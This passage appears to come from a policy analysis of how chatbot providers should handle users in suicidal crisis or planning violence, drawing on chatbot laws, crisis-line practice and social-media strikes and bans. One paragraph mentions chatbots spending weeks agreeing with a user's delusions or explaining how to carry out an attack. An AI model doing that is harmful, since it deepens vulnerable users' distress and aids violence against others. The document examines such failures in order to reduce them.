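China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Under that draft, a person at the company must take over the conversation when a user explicitly says they intend suicide or self-harm, and the company must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The wording of these duties may change in the final rules.

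| | California's SB 243 | New York's law | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | referral to a crisis service | referral to a crisis service | human takeover and a call to a guardian or emergency contact, if the intent is explicit |
| Long session | break reminder every three hours for known minors | reminder every three hours that the companion is not human | prompt to pause after two hours |
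| Minors | limits on sexual content | no separate rules | special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | regulators |

Both American laws therefore act mainly on the reply and the session. Neither closes companion chat to minors or requires the company to ban a user or tell a parent. California's rules for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives a company some reason to avoid finding out. A company that predicts its users' ages can't easily claim not to know, so OpenAI's system may bring it more legal duties than a service that only asks for a birth date.

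The Chinese proposal would keep the conversation open in an explicit crisis and have a person take over from the chatbot. A trained person could ask Marek whether he has taken anything and stay with him until help arrives. But staffing would be hard at ChatGPT's size. If a person spent half an hour with each of the 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI would need about 15,000 full-time staff. Like police referrals, takeovers could also discourage people from confiding in the chatbot.

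California will start collecting evidence on 1 July 2027, when operators must begin reporting annually how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts won't show whether anyone called, or whether one user received the same referral a hundred times, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did.

More laws may follow. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and criticises those that copy age verification and blanket bans from social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues instead for a legal duty of care, so that companies could not simply withdraw protections they now offer voluntarily. The two proposals are easier to combine than their supporters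 suggest, because a duty of care can let a company choose the narrowest measure that works.

### Is it proportionate to restrict everyone under 18?

The rule for when to act applies here if p is the share of the class at serious risk. Suppose that one teenager in 100 would come to serious harm through a companion chatbot, and that closing open-ended chat would do that teenager 200 units of good. If the other 99 each lose a pastime worth 1 unit, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, and closing chat is justified because the 1% at risk exceeds it. If they each lose a tutor worth 5 units, the threshold rises to 5/205, or about 2.4%, and closing chat is not justified.

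The real numbers are unknown, but the comparison supports treating companion chat and general assistants differently. Character.AI's rule took away one feature, and most minors can find a substitute for it. Closing ChatGPT to teenagers would also take away homework help, translation and answers to questions they are too embarrassed to ask at home. Removing romantic role-play from ChatGPT would take much less away from them and target the same risk.

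These averages don't show that the rule could do some teenagers more harm than good. A boy who has told only a chatbot that he wants to die may belong to the 1% whom the rule is meant to protect, and also be the person it hurts most. Even where the rule is justified, that risk weakens the case for closing the service abruptly and is a reason to reduce access gradually and provide a way to reach a human.

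Age is also a crude measure of vulnerability. Marek is 41, so neither company's rule covers him, although that night he is in more danger than almost any teenager on the service. Jesse Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the Tumbler Ridge attack, old enough to have left a teen service. A rule that treats 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike is probably too loose for the younger group or too strict for the older one.

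Class rules are still attractive because a provider can apply them before anyone is in crisis and without reading users' private disclosures. They work best when the restriction is mild, like a less detailed answer about weapons, or when the feature itself seems to cause the harm. A provider that wants to restrict more should first try narrower options: ending romantic role-play, limiting late-night sessions, and allowing older teenagers more than younger ones. If long, intimate chats still harm teenagers after those changes, the case for closing such chats to all minors becomes much stronger.

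## How crisis lines and clinicians match the response to the risk

A rule for all minors applies equally to a girl who wants help with algebra and one who has told only a chatbot that she wants to die. Crisis lines and hospitals ask questions to tell such people apart, then look for the mildest response that will keep each person safe. They have done this for decades, so researchers have had time to study parts of it.

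### Asking about suicide directly

Many hospitals and crisis services assess risk with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. In the short version, the interviewer asks whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. If they have thought about killing themselves, the interviewer also asks whether they have considered a method, intend to act, or have a plan. Everyone is asked whether they have ever attempted suicide or prepared to, and how recently. Someone who only wishes they were dead would usually get a referral, while someone with intent, a plan or a recent attempt needs help at once.

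When Marek writes at 11:30 p.m. that nobody would miss him, he may be answering the first question, but he has said nothing about the rest. He may be asking about the medicines because he is considering them as a method of suicide or because he has a headache. A counsellor would ask him which it was, while a classifier can only infer it from his wording.

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 local centres that people can call, text or message online. Its *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives the two required questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors should ask within about five minutes, or five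 to seven messages in a text conversation.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act and their "buffers", such as people or plans that give them a reason to live. Two people who use the same words can face very different levels of danger because one has buffers and the other doesn't, and a classifier that looks only for warning signs would miss that difference.

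A chatbot could easily use this part of the method. Asking Marek whether he is thinking of killing himself takes one turn and does little harm if the answer is no. He may lie, as he could to a counsellor, particularly if he expects a truthful answer to bring police to his home.

### Safety plans and follow-up

The counsellor and the person then make a safety plan, ideally in writing. It lists the warning signs of a crisis, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make the person's surroundings safer. Marek might list late nights alone with the dismissal letter as a warning sign, write down his sister's number, and arrange for a neighbour to look after the medicines for a while.

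Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues published the best-known evidence for safety planning in 2018. They studied suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five departments, 1,186 patients made a safety plan and staff then phoned them at least twice. At the other four, 454 patients had usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second showed suicidal behaviour, or about one fewer case for every 44 patients. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. They also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

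The psychiatrist Jerome Motto tested follow-up on its own with 843 people who had been hospitalized in a depressive or suicidal state and had then turned down further treatment. He randomly chose about half of them to receive short, friendly letters for five years. Fewer people in that group died by suicide in the first two years, but the difference then shrank. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, describes such messages as one of the few strategies that have shown an effect on suicide deaths, although later trials with postcards, emails and texts have had mixed results.

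A chatbot usually waits for the user to write, so Marek would hear nothing the next morning unless he opened the app. The provider could offer to message users in distress the following day, and even a weak flag could justify the offer. But Motto's letters came from people who had met the patients, so an automatic message may not have the same effect. The provider would also have a commercial interest in bringing people back to its product, so an independent clinician should approve the messages.

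### When a crisis line sends help without consent

Counsellors at 988 consider a person at imminent risk if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, counsellors must try the least invasive response first, such as agreeing on a plan or involving a friend. They call emergency services without the person's consent only if the person cannot or will not help keep themselves safe, or if an attempt is already under way.

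The policy also requires the centre to confirm that the responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether a milder approach could have worked. A chatbot company could review its police referrals in the same way.

Crisis lines rarely send emergency services. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from the organisation that runs the 988 crisis line, analysed calls from late 2019 to 2023 to centres that reported their data. The centres sent emergency services on 38,759 of about 1.97 million calls, or 2.0%. Where the records are clear, the caller had agreed in slightly more than half of cases. Roughly one call in 120 led to a dispatch without the caller's agreement.

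Emergency dispatch is much rarer than public fear of it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40% that they would have to go to hospital. Even rare police referrals by chatbot companies could deter users in the same way.

Centres also differed widely in how often they sent emergency services. In 2007 data from four centres, one did so on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a caller's chance of a police visit depended partly on which centre answered.

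According to Drapeau's summary, *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould et al., 2016) draws on forms that 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in about 491 calls they judged to involve imminent risk. In 39% of these calls, the counsellors believed they had reduced the danger enough to make a rescue unnecessary. They sent emergency services with the caller's cooperation in 19% of the 491 calls and without it in 25%.

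The study shows that talking to callers often makes it unnecessary to send emergency services, even in severe cases. However, the counsellors judged their own success, and the figures don't show how many callers were still alive a month later. Counsellors can also do too little. When researchers listened to crisis calls in 2003 and 2004, they found 33 suicide attempts in progress, and the centres sent emergency services to only six of them. This finding led to the network's first guidelines on imminent risk.

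Some critics want to end dispatch without consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for crisis care that depends on the caller's agreement. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the December 2022 version of the policy dropped the euphemism "active rescue" but was "not that different" in practice. Ending dispatch completely would be hard to defend when someone is losing consciousness after an attempt. The critics' case is stronger for people who are still talking, because a frightening visit may end the only conversation they were willing to have.

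Many places can also send a mobile team of mental health workers, a step between talking and the police. NRI (2025), a research institute that studies US mental health systems, reports that in one state the contact centre resolved 78% of crises by itself and sent a mobile team to another 21%. Those teams resolved 72% of their cases without more intensive care. A chatbot provider has no such team, and if it goes straight from a helpline number to a police referral, it skips the step that resolved most of the crises that a conversation could not.

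### Why NICE advises against risk scores

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advises against turning the answers to these questions into a score and reserving treatment for the people who score highest. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that NICE, in its 2022 guideline on self-harm, tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

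The main reason is that the tools predict poorly. A 2023 *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* puts their positive predictive value below 5%, meaning that fewer than one in 20 people they mark as high-risk go on to do what the tool predicted. The letter's conclusion that the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time is true only of their high-risk ratings.

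Low ratings can be just as misleading. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, 17 people die by suicide in the UK every day. Five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. Suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating may be useless within days.

Even when 80% of the patients who die had been rated low-risk, the ratings can be informative about groups, but they can still be a bad way to choose who gets help. Suppose a service rates 5,000 of its 100,000 patients as high-risk, and 100 patients die, 80 of whom it had rated low-risk. Then 20 of the 5,000 high-risk patients die, or 0.4%, compared with 0.08% of the others. The high-risk patients are nearly five times as likely to die, yet 4,980 of them survive, and a service that treated only that group would miss 80 of the 100 people who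 die.

Some researchers argue that NICE's review of the evidence had shortcomings, and better tools may be developed. But they would have to be far more accurate than current ones before a hospital could safely send home everyone who scores low.

A chatbot provider that suspends people with high suicide scores would be making a mistake similar to the hospital's denial of care to people with low scores, because it would take away a possible source of support. Under the rule for when to act, a predictive value of 5% would justify a suspension only if a rightful one did more than 19 times as much good as a wrongful one did harm.

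NICE's advice doesn't rule out classifiers. Detecting that someone has written about suicide is easier than predicting whether they will attempt it, and a reviewer can check the detection by reading the chat. A provider can use a flag to prompt a direct question, show a helpline or bring in a trained person. The user's answer and needs should then guide the next step.

The guideline covers self-harm but doesn't address threats to others. Violence is also difficult to predict, but wrongly deciding to wait can lead to someone else's death. A provider may have to act on a prediction of violence, once a person has read the evidence.

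### Callers who ring a hundred times a month

Frequent callers to crisis lines are the closest parallel to a chatbot user with hundreds of flagged messages. In *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, and found that about 3% of callers made 60% of the calls. In *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines*, Mishara and Côté (2024) report that 185 callers made 11,255 calls to the US national line in October 2020, or 7% of the total. The true number of frequent callers there is lower, because some internet phone services route many people through a single number.

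The evidence suggests that frequent callers have serious needs, although helpline workers have often suspected them of being bored or manipulative. Pirkis and colleagues found that they were often isolated, with major mental and physical health problems. Of 69 frequent callers who answered a survey, 59% said they had nobody else to talk to and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. Mishara, Côté and Dargis reviewed 27 studies in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers* and concluded that frequent callers are at least as suicidal as other callers.

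Helplines limit frequent callers mainly because their calls may keep other people waiting. Samaritans, the main British helpline, sets out its rules in *I have been restricted from calling*. Anyone who spends 20 hours talking to volunteers or makes 100 calls within 30 days hears a recorded message asking them to contact a support team. The team discusses with the caller why they are calling so much, and the two may agree on a plan that lets the caller keep talking to volunteers. If the caller doesn't contact the team, or the team thinks the restriction should stay, it lasts 30 days.

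Character.AI's active users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical user would reach the Samaritans' 20-hour limit in ten days.

The limits can hurt callers in a crisis. *The Samaritans*, an opinion piece by Hunt in the *Morning Star*, describes how Helen Timson rang during a crisis after her mother's death and heard the recorded message instead of a volunteer. The support team worked only during office hours. It later offered her calls at agreed times, but she said her needs were unpredictable, and she has decided never to ring again. Hunt also complains that the rules are hard to find, so callers can cross a limit without knowing it exists. One case can't show how often this happens, but a warning at 15 hours would have been an easy way to avoid the shock.

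Little research examines how limits affect callers, because most studies measured the burden on the helpline. Hall and Schlosar found in *Repeat Callers and the Samaritan Telephone Crisis Line* that a Canadian branch cut its time on the phone with repeat callers from 172 hours to 82 within five months of restricting them. The time saved doesn't show whether the callers recovered, found help elsewhere or gave up. Mishara and colleagues list ten recommendations for helping frequent callers, including limits, personal plans and a dedicated helper, but say there is too little evidence to support or reject any of them.

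LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for crisis services around the world, warns that punitive denial of service and discretionary limits are neither effective nor appropriate and could be harmful. It recommends talking openly with people about how often they call, and suggests that services consider the model Pirkis and colleagues proposed, in which a specially trained worker agrees on goals and calling times with each person. This would limit how much people use the service, but they could still ring the ordinary line at any time in an acute crisis.

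Lifeline Australia tested a similar idea in 2024, as described in its *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025). Experienced workers phoned some frequent callers at scheduled times, when the callers were not in crisis, and helped them prepare for the next crisis. The participants' own calls fell from an average of 65 in 30 days to 30, and their talk time fell from 22 hours to 11.

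This is promising, but the trial had no comparison group. People who join in an unusually bad month would probably call less later anyway. Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers in the United States fell below the threshold of 30 calls the next month, in some cases because the helpline had limited their calls. A randomised trial could separate the effect of the scheduled calls from the decline that would have happened without them.

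### Ending abusive calls

Helplines treat abuse separately from frequent use. LifeLine International tells services to have a separate policy for each, because someone who rings 100 times out of loneliness has different needs from someone who rings to harass a volunteer.

| | Very frequent callers | Abusive callers |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritans | restriction after 20 hours or 100 calls in 30 days, with a possible support plan | number barred for 90 days, then for 12 months if the abuse continues |
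| 988 Lifeline | counsellors listen for needs that earlier calls missed | end of the conversation, but no blocking or banning |
| LifeLine International's advice | open discussion and agreed plans | a separate policy that protects staff |

988 Lifeline's *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020) teaches counsellors to distinguish abuse from the anger of a person in distress. They ask directly whether there is an emergency, including thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else, then explain what the line can offer and end the conversation if the abuse continues. Anthropic similarly exempts Claude users at imminent risk from having their conversations ended.

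Although centres may not block callers, when other measures have failed they may send a repeatedly abusive caller to a recorded message with instructions to ring 911 in an emergency. The centre must first assess that the caller is not at risk and consult the national organisation. This may feel like a block to the caller, but a crisis line that must assess someone's risk before barring them is less likely to shut out a suicidal person than a system that bars people by counting flags.

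### Restriction, abandonment and the duty to warn

These rules are based on three principles from medicine and law. Under the principle of the least restrictive alternative, nobody should lose more freedom than their safety, or other people's, requires. In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), a US appeals court ruled that before confining a confused elderly woman to a psychiatric hospital, the authorities had to consider milder options, such as supervised care in the community. Crisis lines apply this principle to phone calls. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, for example, commits the centre's staff to the "least restrictive intervention possible".

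For a chatbot provider, this means imposing a ban only after deciding that a careful reply, a restriction on one subject or a pause would not be enough. The mildest remedy must also be capable of working, and a helpline message probably won't work the hundredth time it is sent.

The rule against abandonment concerns how care ends. A clinician may stop treating a patient, even an abusive one, but should give reasonable notice, help the patient find someone else and not leave during an emergency. Critics of helpline limits also speak of abandonment. Mishara and colleagues note that cutting off frequent callers "may be considered as abandoning callers who are in need of help".

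The legal rule probably doesn't apply to chatbot users, who are not normally patients, but the reason for it often does, because a user may depend on something the provider can suddenly take away. A provider could meet most of the standard by warning users before suspending them, telling them where else to go, and first checking whether they are in crisis. It would have to skip the warning for someone using the model to plan an attack, as a clinician might with a violent patient.

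The duty to warn protects people outside the conversation. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman the psychologist could have identified. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

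In the "duty to warn" case, the psychologist did contact the police, but that wasn't enough. A company that reports a user and considers the matter closed could repeat that failure, particularly if the police don't know whom the user has named. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police is an imminent and credible risk, but that threshold doesn't specify who should tell the possible victim.

The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which is why OpenAI denies having such a relationship in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Helplines have set limits to confidentiality in their own policies. If a counsellor and caller can't agree on a less invasive plan, 988 Lifeline (2024) expects the counsellor to call emergency services over imminent harm to the caller or to others. Samaritans may pass on information for reasons that include threats to life and risks to identifiable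 children.

A broad duty could also backfire. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so the estimate is uncertain, but it is a reason to keep any duty for chatbot companies narrow and clear.

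### How far a chatbot resembles a crisis line

Crisis services try to keep people talking because the conversation usually helps, or at least does little harm. A chatbot, unlike a counsellor, may spend weeks agreeing with someone's delusions or explain how to carry out an attack. The presumption in favour of staying in contact therefore applies only while the model is responding well. If Marek's chatbot has spent the evening confirming that his colleagues are watching him, the provider needs to change how it responds before claiming that ending the conversation would abandon him.

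ChatGPT also operates on a larger scale than 988. The health research organisation KFF reports in *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* that 988 now receives more than 600,000 contacts a month. OpenAI's 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users worldwide show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. If OpenAI sent emergency services to 2% of them, it would make about 24,000 dispatches a week, compared with about 12,000 a month for 988 at the same rate.

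Lifeline Australia could answer only 83% of its crisis calls in 2014, so limiting frequent callers gave others a better chance of getting through. A chatbot has no queue, so Marek's tenth chat of the day doesn't keep anyone else waiting. The helplines' main reason for restricting heavy users therefore doesn't apply to chatbots. Much of their reason for barring abusive users doesn't apply either, since there is no volunteer to protect.

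Dependence remains a concern. Pirkis and colleagues concluded that anonymous, unlimited access to helplines reinforces frequent calling, and chatbots are even easier to access. But this is a reason for agreed limits, such as a bedtime the user chooses, more than for a lockout. What replaces the lost conversations also matters, because many frequent callers already use other services and find that these don't meet their needs.

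A chatbot can't hear slurred speech or visit someone's home, and it may not know where they are. Crisis counsellors who work by text have some of the same problems. Unlike most of these counsellors, a chatbot may have months of earlier conversations to draw on. Lifeline Australia found that frequent callers disliked having to retell their story each time. A model that remembered Marek's safety plan could begin with his sister's number instead of general advice. The same memory would feel more like surveillance if he thought the company might use it to report him.

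Clinicians have started to test whether chatbots can do triage. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between, which is where a question like Marek's would probably fall. Newer models may do better. The test also used single questions without any history, whereas a crisis counsellor would rate the person after asking about intent, means and buffers.

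Clinical teams that published work on chatbots in 2026, such as the one that reviewed conversations with Ash, mostly treated a flag as the start of an assessment. This requires enough trained people to read the flags. At ChatGPT's scale, the model would have to ask the first questions and refer only people with worrying answers to those reviewers.

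## How social platforms use warnings, strikes and bans

Crisis line centres handle few enough calls to question each caller. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have billions of users, so they rely, like ChatGPT, on automatic detectors that make many mistakes. The platforms limit the damage from these mistakes with graduated penalties, which start mild and get harsher only if someone keeps breaking the rules.

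The mildest step is to hide or delete a single post. The platform may then explain which rule the post broke and warn the user. A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards later penalties and usually expires after a set time. Enough strikes lead to temporary limits, such as a week without posting, and eventually to a ban.

### Meta's strike system

Meta eased Facebook's lower-level penalties in February 2023. The Oversight Board (2023), an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, had complained that the old system could be disproportionate and opaque. Under that system, users could quickly get a 30-day block on posting, which they called "Facebook jail".

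Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, gave Meta's reasons for changing its penalties. Long blocks frustrated well-meaning people and taught them little about the rules. Some had only made a joke, such as telling a friend they were coming to kidnap her when they meant to take her out for dinner. The blocks also kept some persistent offenders on the site longer, because someone who can't post can't collect further strikes.

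The ladder in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, which the company updated in November 2024, still follows the 2023 reform.

| Strikes | Usual penalty on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | a warning |
| 2 to 6 | temporary loss of particular features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | one day without posting or commenting |
| 8 | three days |
| 9 | seven days |
| 10 or more | 30 days, and a ban if the violations continue |

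Meta skips the lower steps for posts that promote suicide, terrorism or child exploitation. It penalizes these immediately and, in severe cases, removes the account.

Meta found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. Bickert concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. But Meta gave no comparison group, and many of these users might have behaved just as well without a warning. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), based on interviews with people who work in moderation, reports a similar impression, that most violators are not repeat offenders.

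A high threshold can still separate occasional offenders from persistent ones. If one user in five reoffended after each strike, only about 64 of every million people with a first strike would reach a seventh. Almost everyone who got that far would be unusual, perhaps because they were determined to break the rules or because they wrote things that the detector kept flagging by mistake.

Meta has since changed how people get strikes. In January 2025 it announced that its automatic systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. According to a copy of Meta's page *Creating opportunities to remove strikes*, people can remove a first strike by completing a short educational exercise, and millions have done so.

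The rules remain hard to understand. In 2026, the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* pointed out that one Meta page puts the 30-day block at five strikes and another at ten. Instagram also counts strikes but never temporarily suspends an account for them. Its main intermediate penalty is a block on live broadcasting.

The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which doesn't prevent ordinary posts like these threats. Meta banned him after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Oversight Board upheld the ban but suggested that a read-only period, during which a user can't post, would have been more likely to influence such behaviour.

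How long strikes last matters as much as how many a platform allows. Facebook's strikes expire after a year. YouTube gives a warning first and, according to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Suppose a detector wrongly flags the same crime novelist once a month. She would lose her YouTube channel in the fourth month, but on Facebook she would get a one-day block in the seventh. A harmless Facebook user wrongly flagged once every two years would never get past a warning, because each strike would expire before the next one. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the ended chats that count toward pausing an account will also expire.

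### Deleting a comment or hiding it

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022 to compare users whose comments scored just above and just below the cutoffs of a classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one cutoff and deleted those above a higher one, and it warned the writer only when it deleted a comment.

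First-time offenders whose comments fell just below the deletion cutoff had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deleting the original comment lowered this average by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced the number of comments people posted from about 13 to between 8 and 9. After four weeks, the fall in commenting had largely faded, but the fall in rule-breaking had not. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on either.

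Repeat offenders also could not post for a day. Over the 28 days after that block, they had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted, compared with 0.19 fewer for first-time offenders. The margins of error overlap so much that the block may have had no effect beyond that of the deletion and the warning. The method also measures effects only near the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about people who make explicit threats.

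*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12% in the first trial, and views of offensive posts by 95% in the second. People did not visit the site more often, post more or write less offensive content in either trial. Grüning and Katsaros think the main difference from deletion on Facebook is that Nextdoor did not tell anyone what it had hidden.

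Their explanation is plausible, but the trials don't test it directly. Nextdoor randomly chose whose feeds to filter, not whose posts to hide, so the trials mainly measured how readers behave when they see fewer offensive posts. In the second trial, fewer than one in 1,000 posts that the control group viewed were offensive, so removing nearly all of them changed little of what people saw.

ChatGPT's message routing is more like hiding content than deleting it, because users get a different reply without learning why. The missing explanation matters little for a suicidal person, because there is no rule they need to learn. But someone who keeps asking for help with violence might be more likely to stop if told plainly that the request broke a rule.

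### Whether explanations help

Most people whose posts are removed disagree with the decision. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after they had a post removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate.

Explaining why a post was removed seems to reduce later violations. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations lowered the odds that moderators would remove a later post. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users, who broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if moderators had explained it.

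These studies are observational, and moderators may explain themselves more often to people who seem likely to listen. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) partly addressed this problem by using the delay before moderators removed a comment on ChangeMyView, Reddit's debating forum. It found that removal itself reduced later rule-breaking there, but found no other improvement in behaviour.

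The evidence is less encouraging for serious violations. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million Reddit moderation notices from 2021 to 2025. They counted people as compliant if they kept posting and moderators rarely had to act against them again. The average compliance score was 0.88 after formatting mistakes and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. For harmful content, longer messages were followed by more repeat violations, possibly because moderators write more to the worst offenders, though *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) cites evidence that longer explanations generally work better.

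Zhou and colleagues conclude that a message can stop people who post harmful content from participating but rarely makes them better users. They recommend account-level measures and graduated penalties for such people. A chatbot provider could reasonably do the same, giving a short explanation to someone who has misunderstood a rule and using human review for someone who keeps asking for help with an attack.

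### Warnings to people who search for abuse material

Some platforms intervene before a person has seen or posted anything. From March 2022 to August 2023, Pornhub's British site showed a warning and a chatbot called reThink to anyone who searched for sexual images of children. The chatbot offered to connect them with Stop It Now, a confidential service that helps people stop or avoid such behaviour.

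Pornhub trialled a chatbot that showed deterrence messages to people who searched for child abuse material. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counted 2.8 million displays of the chatbot. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 82% of cases the person did not search for such material again in that session. Searches for abuse material also fell during the trial, and Scanlan told WIRED that "the deterrence messages do work" (*A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*).

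The trial had no untreated control group, so some of these people might have stopped after one search anyway. Others may have moved to another site. The *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report* adds that Pornhub had shown the warning without the chatbot since March 2021, which makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

Few people sought help. According to the IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation*, 1,656 displays led to a request for more information, or about one in 1,700. Scanlan's slides on the trial add that 490 users visited Stop It Now's website and that the evaluators identified 68 callers. The warning may still be worthwhile if some of those calls prevented abuse, since it costs almost nothing to show.

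Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran a randomised comparison on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network. For 70 days in 2025, people who searched for abuse material saw one of eight persuasive messages or a neutral one, each with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. All eight drew more clicks than the neutral message, and those about the harm to children drew the most. People clicked the link in 8.7% of warnings before the campaign and 15.7% during it, though Ahmia had also moved the link to the top of the page. The number of searches did not detectably fall.

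The strongest evidence that warnings deter people comes from experiments with fake websites. Researchers offered visitors what looked like access to illicit material and showed some of them a warning first. Those who saw a legal warning left more often than those who saw none, and messages offering confidential therapy worked about as well.

Chatbot companies could use Ahmia's method to improve their helpline messages. They could show people in distress one of several messages at random, all offering real help, and count how many people tapped the number in each. Within weeks, a company with ChatGPT's traffic would know which wording led more people to call, something clinicians' ratings can't measure.

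### Bans, migration and evasion

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, two forums devoted to insulting fat people and Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 100 million posts and comments. More of the forums' members left Reddit than expected, and those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The other forums they joined did not become more hateful. The study covers only Reddit, so it can't show what the people who left did next.

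Reddit later tried a milder measure called a quarantine, which puts a forum behind a warning page and keeps it out of search results. *Quarantined!* (2022), by Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, found that about 80% fewer new members joined one quarantined forum and 58% fewer joined another. The existing members were as misogynistic or racist as before.

When whole communities leave a platform, they tend to shrink but sometimes become more extreme. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021) tracked r/The_Donald and r/Incels as they moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after the move, but former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

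Displacement can also cancel out a ban completely. The social network Parler, popular with the American far right, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (2023) found that its users spent correspondingly more time on similar sites. In the formula for the value of a ban, that would put e, the chance that a banned person continues elsewhere, close to 1.

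When a user moves to another site, a social platform can still count that as a partial success because the person usually loses followers. The Instagram user who threatened the journalist kept posting on other sites, but to far fewer people. A chatbot user has no followers, so a person who moves to another company's model that answers the same questions loses only their old chats.

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) examines 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each consisting of a banned editor's old account and the new one they returned with. The new accounts often had similar usernames, edited the same pages and used similar language. A simple statistical model ranked the correct old account at or near the top of its list of candidates almost every time.

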